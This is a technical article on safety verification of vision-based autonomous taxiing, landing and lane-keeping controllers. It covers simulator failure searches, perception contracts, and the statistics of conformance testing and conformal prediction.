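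The number of runs matters because each one covers the whole runway in real time. That takes about three minutes, according to He and Schumann in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, so 4,000 runs on one simulator would take more than eight days. He and colleagues say only that their own number of runs was very low.

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, varied the starting offset and heading and measured how the success rate depends on the permitted offset. With a limit of 30 feet (9.1 m), almost no runs succeeded. With 40 feet (12.2 m), about half did, and with 50 feet (15.2 m), all did. Starts to the left of the line succeeded much more often than starts to the right.

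Time of day affected the success rate here too. With the 40-foot limit, the rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark, and later ones contained the aircraft's shadow. The network was trained only on images from 9 am.

The team also simulated camera faults, which the other TaxiNet searches left out. In runs of 1,500 images each, they varied brightness and contrast and found the system very sensitive to both. They also put a black square 10 pixels wide on the image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions the square did little harm, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could greatly increase the offset. Of the two networks He and Schumann compared in this test, the one with better overall performance was more sensitive to dirt.

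One failure in the brightness and contrast experiment had nothing to do with perception. The aircraft had run out of fuel and never moved.

### Working backwards from the runway edge

A search that simulates whole runs renders a new image at every step of every run. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, avoided most of this work by dividing offset, heading and distance along the runway into a grid of about a million states, rendering one image for each, and recording the resulting steering command. They then worked backwards from the states off the runway to find every state that leads to one of them. This took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a run from every grid state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

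The result showed an unusually large group of failing states at one point on the runway. The network had mistaken a marking at the side for the centre line. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. The failure also disappeared at night, when the marking was too dark to see, although darkness caused other failures by hiding the real centre line. A random search needed 145 runs on average to find the marking failure. At that rate, 100 random runs would miss it about half the time.

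This method is still approximate because it interpolates between simulator samples. It also scales poorly, since each new parameter multiplies the size of the grid. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a neural network, which let them cover three times of day and two cloud conditions on each of five runways. They used the Stanford version of TaxiNet, with its heavily averaged images. On the runway they examined in detail, neither cloud nor the evening shadow made much difference, so the shadow failure that two other teams had found did not appear in this network.

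### How the choices affect the findings

| Study | What the search varies | Requirement | How it chooses runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Start, weather, time of day | Within 1.5 m after 10 s | Mostly at random |
| Julian and colleagues | Image disturbance at each step | Within 10 m | Reinforcement learning |
| He and colleagues | Start, time of day, camera faults | Often within 40 feet (12.2 m) | Near the safety boundary |
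| Chakraborty and Bansal | Start, time of day | Within 10 m | Backwards from unsafe states |

The requirement alone can decide the result, as the NASA success rates showed when the limit rose from 30 to 50 feet.

The range of scenarios matters as much. If it includes starting states from which no controller could recover, some failures would happen even with perfect perception. Fremont and colleagues excluded such states. Chakraborty and Bansal kept them, but repeated the calculation with perfect estimates to see which failures the network caused.

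The best search method depends on how common failures are. Random sampling suited the original TaxiNet, which failed in nearly half of all runs. For a system that fails once in a million runs, random sampling would take far too many runs, and a directed search would be necessary. Fremont and colleagues prefer to vary parameters such as weather rather than individual pixels, because the resulting failures could easily occur in reality. Pixel disturbances can still be useful for diagnosis, as the example of the gap between the dashes shows.

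### When a search finds nothing

Julian and colleagues showed that a search can miss failures that exist. They replaced Marabou with random sampling, trying 5,000 random disturbances per image and keeping the most harmful. With a largest pixel change of 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m, whereas disturbances found with Marabou drove it off the taxiway. The searches that found nothing at 0.027 may also have missed failures, since they began near the centre of the taxiway and a different start might have led to one.

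The 400 ordinary Stanford runs were random, so if all of them count as successes, the failure rate in those conditions is below about 0.75 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The bound does not cover skid marks, puddles or rain, because the runs did not include them.

A directed search can also give a failure rate if the analyst corrects for its oversampling of bad conditions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) takes this approach and points out that a method for estimating the probability of failure also finds individual failures, including the most likely one.

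All of these results concern a simulator. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) used real images to test lane detectors trained on simulated ones, and vice versa. A standard accuracy score fell by only 2 to 5 percent, but the paper warns that simulated illusions may differ from real ones in texture, scale and lighting. A small average difference does not rule out a large one in a particular scene, so a simulated failure is best treated as a reason to test that condition on a real vehicle.

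### Using the failures

A diagnosed failure can become an operating limit. For instance, He and Schumann allow their system to taxi only between 9 am and 2:30 pm and only on approved runways. The 2:30 pm cutoff looks too late, since they also report that performance drops after 2 pm. Failures can also supply training data for run-time monitors.

Engineers who reuse failures in this way have to label them by what happened to the aircraft. Chakraborty and colleagues tried labelling images by the size of the network's error instead. Some images with large errors came from runs in which the controller recovered, and some with small errors came from runs that ended off the runway. Changing the error threshold did not solve the problem.

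Failures on the road can also start a new search. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads a failure report from a fleet of cars, finds similar recorded drives and edits them into variants, such as one in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. A video generator renders each variant for seven cameras. Developers use the results to retrain the car's planner and check that later versions pass.

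Retraining can introduce failures that the old network did not have. TaxiNet's specialised version, for example, got worse on ordinary stretches of runway. After retraining, the team therefore has to repeat the whole search, because rerunning only the old failures would miss any new ones.

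## Stating how much perception error the controller can tolerate

A perception contract lists the estimates that are safe in each true state, which gives developers a limit that the next network must meet. A simulator search can show that a network's errors drove an aircraft off the runway, but it does not provide such a limit. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the contract to knowing that a speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps the needle at least 5 mph below the speed limit will not speed, even without knowing the error at any given moment.

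### The two conditions

A contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set of estimates, M(x). Let R be an invariant that proves the loop safe when the controller knows the true state. Miao and colleagues require two things of M:

- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in the chosen range, the network's estimate h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate x̂ in M(x), the next state f(x, g(x̂)) lies in R.

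If conformance and correctness both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays there. Conformance puts the first estimate in M(x), correctness then puts the next state in R, and the same argument applies at every later step.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Any network conforms if M(x) contains every possible estimate, but some of those estimates will usually lead the controller out of R. If M(x) contains only the exact value, the contract is correct, but no real network conforms. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a contract as a balance between the two conditions.

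Neither condition requires a formula for the camera. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes the network's output as the true value plus an unknown error, so a safety analysis needs only a bound on that error. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the map, going from an estimate to its possible error, so that it can be used while the vehicle is running.

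### An example with one number

Suppose the state of a car is just its offset p from the lane centre, in metres. At each step, the controller shifts the car by half the estimated offset p̂, towards where it takes the centre to be:

next p = p − 0.5p̂

The car must stay within 1 m of the centre. With exact estimates, each step halves the offset, so the set of offsets from −1 to 1 is an invariant. An estimate keeps the car in that set if

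−1 ≤ p − 0.5p̂ ≤ 1

which is the same as

2p − 2 ≤ p̂ ≤ 2p + 2

No correct contract for this invariant can allow an estimate outside these limits. When the car is on the centre line, the limits are −2 m and 2 m. When it is 1 m to the right, they are 0 m and 4 m, so the network may place the car up to 3 m too far right but not left of the centre.

Developers can choose a smaller set that suits their network. If the network's error seems never to exceed 0.8 m, they can let M(p) contain every estimate within 0.8 m of p. This contract is correct because the next offset is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 m. It also covers errors that persist from frame to frame. If the network always adds 0.8 m, the car settles 0.8 m left of the centre, which is inside the limit.

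The result also depends on the model of the car's motion. Suppose a side wind can push the car up to 0.2 m per step, and the model leaves this out. At p = 1, the contract allows an estimate of 0.2, for which the controller moves the car only 0.1 m inwards, so the wind can push it out to 1.1 m. Including the wind in the model lowers the highest possible single error limit for all states from 1 m to 0.6 m.

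### The theorem and its proof

Astorga and colleagues prove a more general theorem, in which the controller can have memory and the real surroundings can be more complicated than the model. It has three assumptions:

1. An invariant proves the controller safe when it works with a model of the vehicle and its surroundings and receives the ground truth.
2. The model can match the real vehicle and surroundings. It has a counterpart for every real starting state, and whatever the real vehicle does in response to a command, the model can do something that leads to the same ground truth.
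3. In every state that the real system can reach, the network's estimate satisfies a contract that is correct for this invariant.

The conclusion is that the real system, with its camera and network, is safe.

The model can be much simpler than the world. For instance, it can let the car skid by any amount up to some limit without representing how wet the road is. Astorga and colleagues synthesised some contracts in their lane-keeping study for a fixed speed of 2.8 m/s and others for any speed between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, which apply to more real driving.

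The proof is by induction on the number of steps. It shows that every real state the system reaches has a counterpart in the model that has the same ground truth and satisfies the invariant. This is true at the start because each real starting state has a counterpart in the model, and the invariant contains all the model's starting states.

Now suppose that after some number of steps the real state has a model partner inside the invariant. By the third assumption, the network's estimate satisfies the contract for the current ground truth, so the controller's command keeps the partner inside the invariant whichever move the model makes. The real vehicle then moves, and by the second assumption the model can make a move that leads to the same ground truth. The new real state therefore also has a partner inside the invariant. Safety depends only on the ground truth and the controller's memory,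 which the real system and the model share, so the real system is safe at every step.

The third assumption concerns the reachable states, which an engineer does not know before the proof, so the engineer checks it on a set that contains them. If the contract is built around a fixed invariant R, checking conformance everywhere in R is enough, because the induction only involves states in R. Li and colleagues do not start from an invariant, so they need another set that contains all the reachable states. They point out that a very crude over-approximation will do, and that the contract can then be used to prove a much stronger requirement.

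Engineers can prove the first assumption and the correctness of the contract, because both concern only the controller and a mathematical model. A solver checks correctness by searching for a counterexample, which is a state and an allowed estimate that together lead out of the invariant. Astorga and colleagues used a solver that approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returned false counterexamples. When it found only false ones, they accepted the contract but acknowledged that they had not strictly proved it correct.

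Only testing supports the rest. Measurements of a vehicle can show that it has behaved as the model allows, but not that it always will, and conformance tests on images have the same limit.

### How the tolerance varies with the state

A car in the middle of its lane can steer the wrong way for one step and correct it later, but a car at the edge, or one pointing outwards, may have to steer the right way immediately. In the one-number example, the error the car can tolerate in the dangerous direction falls from 2 m at the centre to 1 m at the edge.

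The taxiing aircraft shows the same effect under the invariant V ≤ 4.5 from the earlier examples, assuming that it is parallel to the line and the network estimates its heading correctly. When the aircraft is on the line, the position estimate can be wrong by about 9.7 m in either direction without taking the aircraft out of the set on the next step. When the aircraft is 2.2 m to one side, the estimate must not place it more than about 1.2 m to the other side. At 2.4 m, that limit shrinks to 0.3 m. The estimate that made the proof fail in the earlier example placed the aircraft 2.2 m on the wrong side, well outside the limit.

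A single error limit for all states has to be strict enough for the least tolerant one. A contract that varies with the state can allow larger errors elsewhere, so more networks can satisfy it. This helps less when a network makes its largest errors near the edge of the lane.

### Relaxing an invariant that is too strict

The tolerance depends on the invariant as well as the state. Suppose the proof for the one-number car uses the rule that the car must never move further from the centre. This rule also keeps the car within 1 m, but it leaves no room for error on the centre line. A relaxed rule lets the car move anywhere within a distance ρ of the centre, and forbids moving further out only beyond that:

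|next p| ≤ max(|p|, ρ)

The table gives the estimates that each rule allows, with ρ = 0.3 m.

| True offset | Stay within 1 m | Never move further out | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2 to 2 | 0 only | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| 0.1 m | −1.8 to 2.2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 m | −1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 m | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

Under the relaxed rule, any network whose error never exceeds 0.3 m can conform to a correct contract. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the car may now move outwards as long as it stays within 0.3 m of the centre.

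Astorga and colleagues relaxed the invariant in their simulated lane-keeping system in the same way. They measured the car's distance from its ideal state by V = √(d² + ψ²), where d is the cross-track error in metres and ψ the heading error in radians, and required the next V to be at most max(V, ρ). They divided the starting states into 40 regions and checked 24,144 images. Every image gave an estimate that preserved the invariant in 22 regions with ρ = 0 and in 30 regions with ρ = 1. None of the other ten regions combined a small cross-track error with a small heading error.

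The car is still safe with a value of 1, even in a lane 4 m wide. It starts within 1.2 m of the centre and 15 degrees of the right direction, so V is initially at most about 1.23. Under the relaxed rule, V never rises above that, which keeps the car inside the lane boundary, 2 m from the centre.

The choice of error measure also determines where a contract is impossible. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) tried three measures on a similar lane-keeping system, each with the rule that the error must never increase. With offset alone, almost none of the network's estimates satisfied the contract in a band along the whole centre line. With the size of the steering command, the band ran diagonally through the states in which the corrections for offset and heading cancel. With a combined measure like V, the problem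 region shrank to a small area around the ideal state. They consider this region less of a problem because a car in those states is centred and pointing along the lane.

### Deriving the requirement without the network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use the safety requirement, the controller and the dynamics to calculate the weakest assumption on perception that guarantees safety. The calculation requires neither a perception network nor images. In their model, the aircraft is safe if and only if its perception module satisfies this assumption.

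They applied the method to TaxiNet, with limits of 8 m on the offset and 35 degrees on the heading. In their simplest model, the offset is left, centre (within 2.7 m of the line) or right, and the heading is left, straight (within about 11.7 degrees) or right. The network therefore has nine possible outputs, and the controller responds to each by going straight, turning left or turning right.

The team first checked that the model is safe with exact estimates. They then let the estimate take any of the nine values in every state. An algorithm marked each estimate that causes the system to break a limit immediately or leads to a state where no later estimate could prevent a violation. The table gives the results for the centre and right side of the taxiway, and the left side mirrors the right.

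| True offset and heading | Safe commands | Estimates allowed, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | All three | 9 |
| Centre, heading right | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right, straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right, heading right | Left | 3 |

In the last row, going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway, and turning right would take its heading past 35 degrees. The controller turns left for three estimates: the correct one, one that wrongly places the aircraft at the centre, and one that wrongly gives its heading as straight. It can therefore tolerate either error, but not both at once.

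Developers can test these rules on single labelled images in any order. The full assumption describes sequences of states and estimates, but Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that any network obeying all the single-image rules also satisfies it. They also derive a version that refers only to the estimates, so that a monitor can check it during operation. For that version, they divided the offset into as many as 101 bands, and processing 101 bands took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

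For the one-number car, the weakest assumption is the interval from 2p − 2 to 2p + 2, because any estimate outside it takes the car more than 1 m from the centre on the next step. The interval of 0.8 m either side of p is a contract fitted to one network. A team can calculate the weakest assumption before it has a network and without supplying an invariant. TaxiNet's industry partner uses the resulting rules to help write requirements for the network. However, as Li and colleagues point out, the weakest assumption contains no information about the actual network. A fitted contract also describes roughly how large that network's errors are in each state.

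Păsăreanu and colleagues need a finite model. In their three-band model, an aircraft 3 m from the line is in the same state as one 7.9 m from it. Contracts can instead use continuous positions and headings, but Astorga and colleagues note that the full set of safe pairs of true values and estimates may then be too complicated to write in a simple logic. They therefore look for a simpler subset that a solver can check.

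### Whether a contract only moves the problem

With a contract, the control proof is complete, but safety depends on the perception system conforming to the contract, which nobody can prove. Hsieh and colleagues concede that their method shifts the verification problem in this way, and offer statistical evidence of conformance instead.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* objects that a contract also gives no measure of safety when the network violates it. One violation ends the guarantee, but the vehicle may still be safe. If the one-number car is on the centre line and the network estimates 1 m, the error exceeds the contract's 0.8 m, but the car moves only 0.5 m. In other cases the vehicle is unsafe. When Miao and colleagues used a learned contract to correct perception in the 45 unsafe CARLA runs, 12 remained unsafe. They found from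 the logs that conformance had failed in all 12.

One argument for a contract is that it turns a vague demand for accuracy into one that developers can test. In the Quanta article that Nautilus reprinted, Luca Carlone of MIT said that perception only has to be "good enough so as not to put safety at risk". A contract defines "good enough" for each state, so developers can check whether the network passes or fails on any image with known ground truth. They can also search for images that make the network break the contract. If they retrain the network but keep the same contract, they need to repeat the conformance tests but not the control proof.

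Such a test can reveal danger that a test drive would miss. Astorga and colleagues describe a simulated car in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road, pointing towards the middle lane. The network detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one, so the controller did not steer back to the right. The car was moving slowly enough to stay within its invariant, so a test of its behaviour alone would have passed, but at a higher speed the same estimate would have broken the invariant. The contract has to hold at every speed in the model, so the estimate violates it even when the car is moving slowly.

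A contract does not remove the unproved assumption about perception, as the objection says, but proofs without contracts usually depend on a similar assumption. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that many analyses rely on accurate and reliable sensing without stating that assumption. A contract makes the assumption explicit enough for a test to refute. Passing the test, however, is evidence only for conditions like those tested. TaxiNet, for example, classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones, so meeting a contract in daylight would be little evidence of meeting it at dusk.

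## Building a perception contract from data and testing the network against it

To fit a contract to a particular network, a team needs labelled images that pair each true state with the network's estimate of it. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has published three algorithms that turn these pairs into a contract. They differ mainly in whether the safety requirement or the data determine how much error the contract allows.

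### Letting safety set the size

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, divide the vehicle's states into rectangular cells and build the contract one cell at a time. In each cell, linear regression fits the network's typical estimate as a function of the true value:

centre = A × (true offset and heading) + b

A and b are constants for the cell, so the centre reflects any regular bias the network has there. The contract allows every estimate within distance r of the centre.

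The algorithm calculates r from the safety requirement. An estimate is unsafe if the controller's response to it would break the invariant. A solver searches all the states in the cell for the unsafe estimate nearest to the centre, and the algorithm sets r just below that estimate's distance from the centre.

Suppose the network in the previous section's one-number car reports, on average, 80 percent of the true offset p, so the centre is 0.8p. The lowest safe estimate is 2p − 2, which is 2 − 1.2p below the centre. In a cell from 0.5 m to 1 m, this gap is smallest at the outer edge, so r is 0.8 m for the whole cell. Splitting the cell at 0.75 m would raise r to 1.1 m in the inner half. The highest safe estimate is at least 2.6 m above the centre, but the contract cannot use that extra room because its range extends equally far above and below the centre.

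A contract built this way is correct by construction. The team also replaced the perception module in the controller's C code with the contract and ran CBMC, a program that searches C code for violations of a stated property. This guards against differences between the formulas and the code that implements them.

The team then measured how often the network conforms to the contract. Their main case study is an electric car in the Gazebo robotics simulator. LaneNet, a widely used lane-detection network, marks the lane lines in each image, and other code converts these into an offset and a heading. The images covered offsets of up to 1.2 m, headings of up to 15 degrees, roads with two, four or six lanes, and both day and dawn lighting. Building a contract took between 5 and 23 minutes, depending mostly on the number of cells (40, 80 or 160). Conformance rose with the number of cells, and with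 160 it exceeded 90 percent in several cells. It was also higher when the test images showed only two-lane roads.

Conformance was close to zero around the lane centre, where the car is safest, because the invariant again required that the combined error in offset and heading never grow. In some of these cells r was tiny. In others the contract allowed no estimates at all, because a small bias made the centre itself unsafe. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the combined error stay below 1.27, the problem at the lane centre disappeared. Conformance stayed low where the car is in real danger, near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards.

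The second case study is CropFollow, which steers a small farm robot between crop rows 0.76 m apart. Its simulated images showed corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. The vehicle, network and steering law all differ from the car's, but the results followed the same pattern. Conformance was low where the tracking error was near zero and where the robot was close to breaking the invariant, and it improved with smaller cells.

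### Learning a formula from counterexamples

Astorga and colleagues replace the ball around a centre with a logical formula, which can describe more complicated sets. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. It labels each training pair positive if the estimate preserves the invariant, and negative if not.
2. A decision-tree learner finds a formula that accepts all the positive pairs and rejects all the negative ones.
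3. A solver searches for a pair that the formula accepts but that breaks the invariant.
4. If the solver finds one, the algorithm adds it to the negative pairs and returns to step 2. Otherwise the formula becomes the contract.

One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the lane centre and pointing 0.10 to 0.16 radians (about 6 to 9 degrees) back towards it. Let y be the true offset in metres and θ the true heading in radians, negative when the car points towards the centre. Let a be the error in the estimated offset and b the error in the estimated heading, each counted as positive if it makes the car steer away from the centre. The contract is then equivalent to two rules:

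- If a + b is below 0.163, b must be below 0.132.
- Otherwise, a + b must be below 0.415 and b must be at most y + 2θ − 0.859.

If neither error steers the car away from the centre, the estimate always passes. The contract also rejects some harmless estimates. Suppose the car is 0.7 m from the centre and points 0.1 radians back towards it, and the network gets the heading right but underestimates the offset by 0.3 m. The correct heading makes b 0, but the second rule requires b to be at most −0.359, so the estimate fails. Yet in the team's model of the car at 2.8 m/s, the car would move closer to the centre on the next step. The contract can reject safe estimates like this one because the algorithm has to exclude every dangerous estimate but only has to include the safe ones in the training data.

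With the relaxed invariant and a fixed speed, the algorithm found contracts for all 30 regions in which every training image was safe, taking 72 seconds each on average. Those formulas used only the errors in offset and heading. When formulas could also use the true and estimated values separately, the algorithm found contracts for 26 regions. When the speed could be anywhere between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, it found contracts for all 30 regions with the richer formulas and 28 with the error-only formulas. For the crop robot, with 7,733 training pairs, it succeeded in all 14 safe regions with either kind of formula, in under five seconds each on average.

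The team also compared its contracts with those from the regression method. Both methods used training images from one road and test images from three. Agreement is the share of test estimates that a contract correctly classified as safe or unsafe. Mixed regions are those where some training images led to unsafe estimates.

| | Regression and radius | Decision tree, errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
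| Average time per region | 5 s | 94 s |
| Average agreement, safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Lowest agreement, safe regions | 71.4% | 99.0% |
| Average agreement, mixed regions | 56.8% | 96.4% |

The decision tree's advantage is largest in the mixed regions, where safe and unsafe estimates lie close together and a ball separates them poorly.

Images from driving gave similar results in the safe regions. Over 800 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, contracts for the relaxed invariant agreed with the correct label for 99.9 percent of estimates in those regions. In the mixed regions, they agreed for 80 percent of estimates with the simpler formulas and 89 percent with the richer ones.

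### Shrinking the environment until the proof works

If a network is too inaccurate in fog or glare, there may be no contract that covers those conditions and is both conformant and correct. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore remove conditions from the set the contract covers. They produce a contract together with an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the analysis supports the system.

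The algorithm samples states and environments at random and fits a centre by regression. It then fits the radius by quantile regression, which finds a curve that lies above a chosen share of the data points. If that share is 91 percent, for example, 91 percent of the sampled estimates fall within the contract. The radius is larger in states where the network makes larger errors.

Next, the algorithm checks whether a Lyapunov function V decreases for every estimate the contract allows. It divides the states into small cells and uses CROWN, which bounds a function's output over a range of inputs, to find an upper limit on how fast V could rise in each cell. If V falls everywhere outside the target set, the contract is correct. If not, the algorithm shrinks the range of environments towards a nominal one, such as clear daylight, and fits a new contract. Li and colleagues show that this process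 eventually succeeds if the system is stable in the nominal environment.

They applied the algorithm to AutoLand, a simulated landing system for fixed-wing aircraft. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position. Other sensors measure its orientation. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 m and follows a 3-degree slope at 10 m/s, far slower than an airliner. The target set contains the states with V at most 6.48, which keeps the position within 3.6 m of the reference path.

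| Images | Conditions varied | Nominal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gazebo | Ambient light 0.2 to 1.2; sun angle −0.1 to 0.6 radians | Light 1.0, angle 0 |
| Google Earth (Heathrow and O'Hare) | Ambient light 0.6 to 1.0; snow level 0 to 0.4 | Light 1.0, no snow |

For both sets of images, the algorithm found conditions in which it could show stability. These conditions formed irregular regions, so a separate limit on each factor would not describe them.

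An earlier version of the landing analysis, from 2023, shows why. It used the same Gazebo ranges but tested whether the aircraft stays within a narrowing corridor, so its results concern safety rather than convergence. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a region with nearly normal light (0.95 to 1.1) and a sun angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the runway's key points. At the same sun angles, the system worked reliably with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, since the sun made up for the dim surroundings. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions failed.

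Engineers usually write an operational design domain by hand. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of images and benchmarks for vision-based landing, defines one that extends from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. The aircraft's sideways angle from the runway centre line must be within 3 degrees, and its vertical path angle between −1.8 and −5.2 degrees. This domain describes where the system is meant to work. Developers could compare it with a domain found by shrinking, which shows where the analysis succeeded for one network and controller, to see which intended conditions still lack support. Shrinking can examine only factors that the team has quantified and varied, such as light and snow.

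### How many images a conformance test needs

To test conformance, a team fixes the contract, draws states and environments at random, and counts how many of the network's estimates lie within the contract. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the result can be from the true rate. With n independent samples, the probability that the measured rate exceeds the true rate by more than a margin ε is at most

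δ = e^(−2nε²)

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.01 at 99.9 percent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, so the team needs about 34,500 samples. If 92 percent of them conform, it can claim a true rate of at least 91 percent.

Hsieh and colleagues used at least 300 images per cell and 90 percent confidence, which gives a margin of 0.062. A cell with a measured rate of 97 percent therefore has a true rate of at least 90.8 percent. That confidence applies to each cell separately, so up to 16 of the 160 bounds could be expected to fail. For all 160 to hold together with 90 percent confidence, the margin would have to be 0.111.

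All these figures describe single images. Suppose a network conforms 99 percent of the time and a run has 300 images, for example 30 seconds at ten images a second. The union bound states that the chance of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the chances for each image. Here the sum is 300 percent, so the bound gives no information. The true figure depends on how the violations are spread:

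- If they are independent, about 5 percent of runs have none.
- If they all occur in the same 1 percent of runs, 99 percent of runs have none.
- If every run has exactly three, no run is free of them.

By the union bound, at most 1 percent of runs contain a violation if the violation rate per image is at most 0.01/300, or about 0.000033. Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to such small rates and would require about 3 billion samples. Far fewer are needed if the test finds no violations. If the true rate were 0.000033, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent samples would be about e^(−0.000033n), which falls to 0.001 at about 207,000 samples.

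Alternatively, the team can test whole runs. If 1 percent of runs contained a violation, the chance of 688 independent runs without one would be 0.99^688, or about 0.001. At 300 images each, these runs again contain about 206,000 images, but the images within a run no longer have to be independent. The table compares these tests at 99.9 percent confidence.

| Claim | Test result needed | Size of test |
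|---|---|---|
| Conformance per image is at most 1 point below the measured rate | Any | 34,500 images |
| At most 1% of 300-image runs contain a violation | No violations | 207,000 independent images |
| The same | At most one violation | 277,000 independent images |
| The same | No violations | 688 independent runs |

The team has to choose the test before seeing the results. If it plans to test 207,000 images and finds a violation, it cannot test 70,000 more and still claim the original confidence.

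The samples also have to resemble what the system encounters in operation. Hsieh and colleagues draw states and simulated environments uniformly, and warn against reading the conformance rate as a probability of safety unless the real distribution is known. For the union bound, the images must come from the states that the vehicle visits in closed loop. A network could do well on samples spread evenly over the lane and still fail often in the few states where the car spends most of its time.

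Testing 688 whole runs also bounds the crash rate without any contract. A contract is more useful when a team wants to reuse the results. For example, the team can test the contract on images recorded outside closed-loop runs, or apply the test results to a new controller whose safety proof needs only the same contract.

### Testing on the data that built the contract

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, but Li and colleagues apply it to the same samples that determine the contract's centre and radius. In an extreme case, a very flexible curve could pass through every sampled estimate, giving 100 percent conformance with a radius of zero, and then miss almost every new estimate.

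The curves used in practice are much simpler than that, so the effect is probably small with tens of thousands of samples. It disappears in the simplest case, where the centre is fixed in advance and the radius is a single number, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then gives the same margin for the same 34,500 samples, even though the data determine the radius. The inequality does not cover a centre and radius that both come from regression and vary with the state.

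Repeating the procedure adds another bias. The algorithm stops at the first contract that passes the stability check, and a sample with unusually small errors gives a contract with a small radius, which is more likely to pass. If the algorithm runs for 12 rounds with 99.9 percent confidence in each, the confidence that all 12 bounds hold is 98.8 percent. Raising that confidence to 99.9 percent would take about 47,000 samples per round.

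A simpler solution is to draw about 34,500 new samples after the algorithm stops and use them only to test the final contract. Hsieh and colleagues describe a separate test set. Reusing data would also inflate their test results less, since the images determine only six numbers per cell and do not directly determine how much error the contract allows. Astorga and colleagues test on new runs, but their agreement figure counts both accepted unsafe estimates and rejected safe ones as mistakes, so it is not a conformance rate.

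### What violations do to the proof

The safety theorem for contracts requires every estimate to conform in every state and environment it covers. Li and colleagues include this condition in their definition, but their algorithm aims only for a chosen rate of conformance. With a target of 90 percent and a margin of 1 point, about 9 percent of the samples used to build the contract lie outside it, so this network is known to violate the theorem's condition. Testing 207,000 images without a violation would be much better evidence, although it would not show that every estimate conforms.

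The vehicle may be safe even when some estimates fall outside the contract. In the 2023 landing analysis, 30 simulated landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which about 410 were outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. Every landing met the requirement, and only one left the reachable set that the team had computed from the contract. But 30 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

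The contract for the one-number car allows errors of up to 0.8 m, and any conforming estimate leaves the car within 0.9 m of the centre. A single error of 1.1 m violates the contract but can then move the car to 1 m at most, which is still within the limit, and the next conforming estimate brings it back to within 0.9 m. Two such errors in a row can move it to 1.05 m, which is over the limit. A proof could therefore allow isolated violations of limited size, but the team would have to test for consecutive violations, which glare or fog can easily cause and a per-image conformance rate does not measure.

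### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into a bound on the next error, without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose a team measures a network's error on 999 images not used for training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 990th error is therefore at least 99 percent, and the team can use that 990th error as the radius of a contract.

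*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* lets the bound vary with the state and uses it in a mathematical safety analysis. As with dividing a contract into cells, this keeps a few difficult states from enlarging the bound everywhere. However, each part of the state space needs its own held-out data.

An error bound for single images has the same problem over long runs as a conformance rate. One way to avoid this is to record the largest error in each run and rank the runs by that error. With 99 held-out runs, the largest error across all of them bounds every error in the next run with a probability of at least 99 percent.

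This method needs only 99 runs, far fewer than 688, because its guarantee is weaker. The 99 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the team might have collected. A single set has a 37 percent chance of producing a bound that more than 1 percent of future runs will exceed. The test with 688 runs reduces that chance to 0.1 percent.

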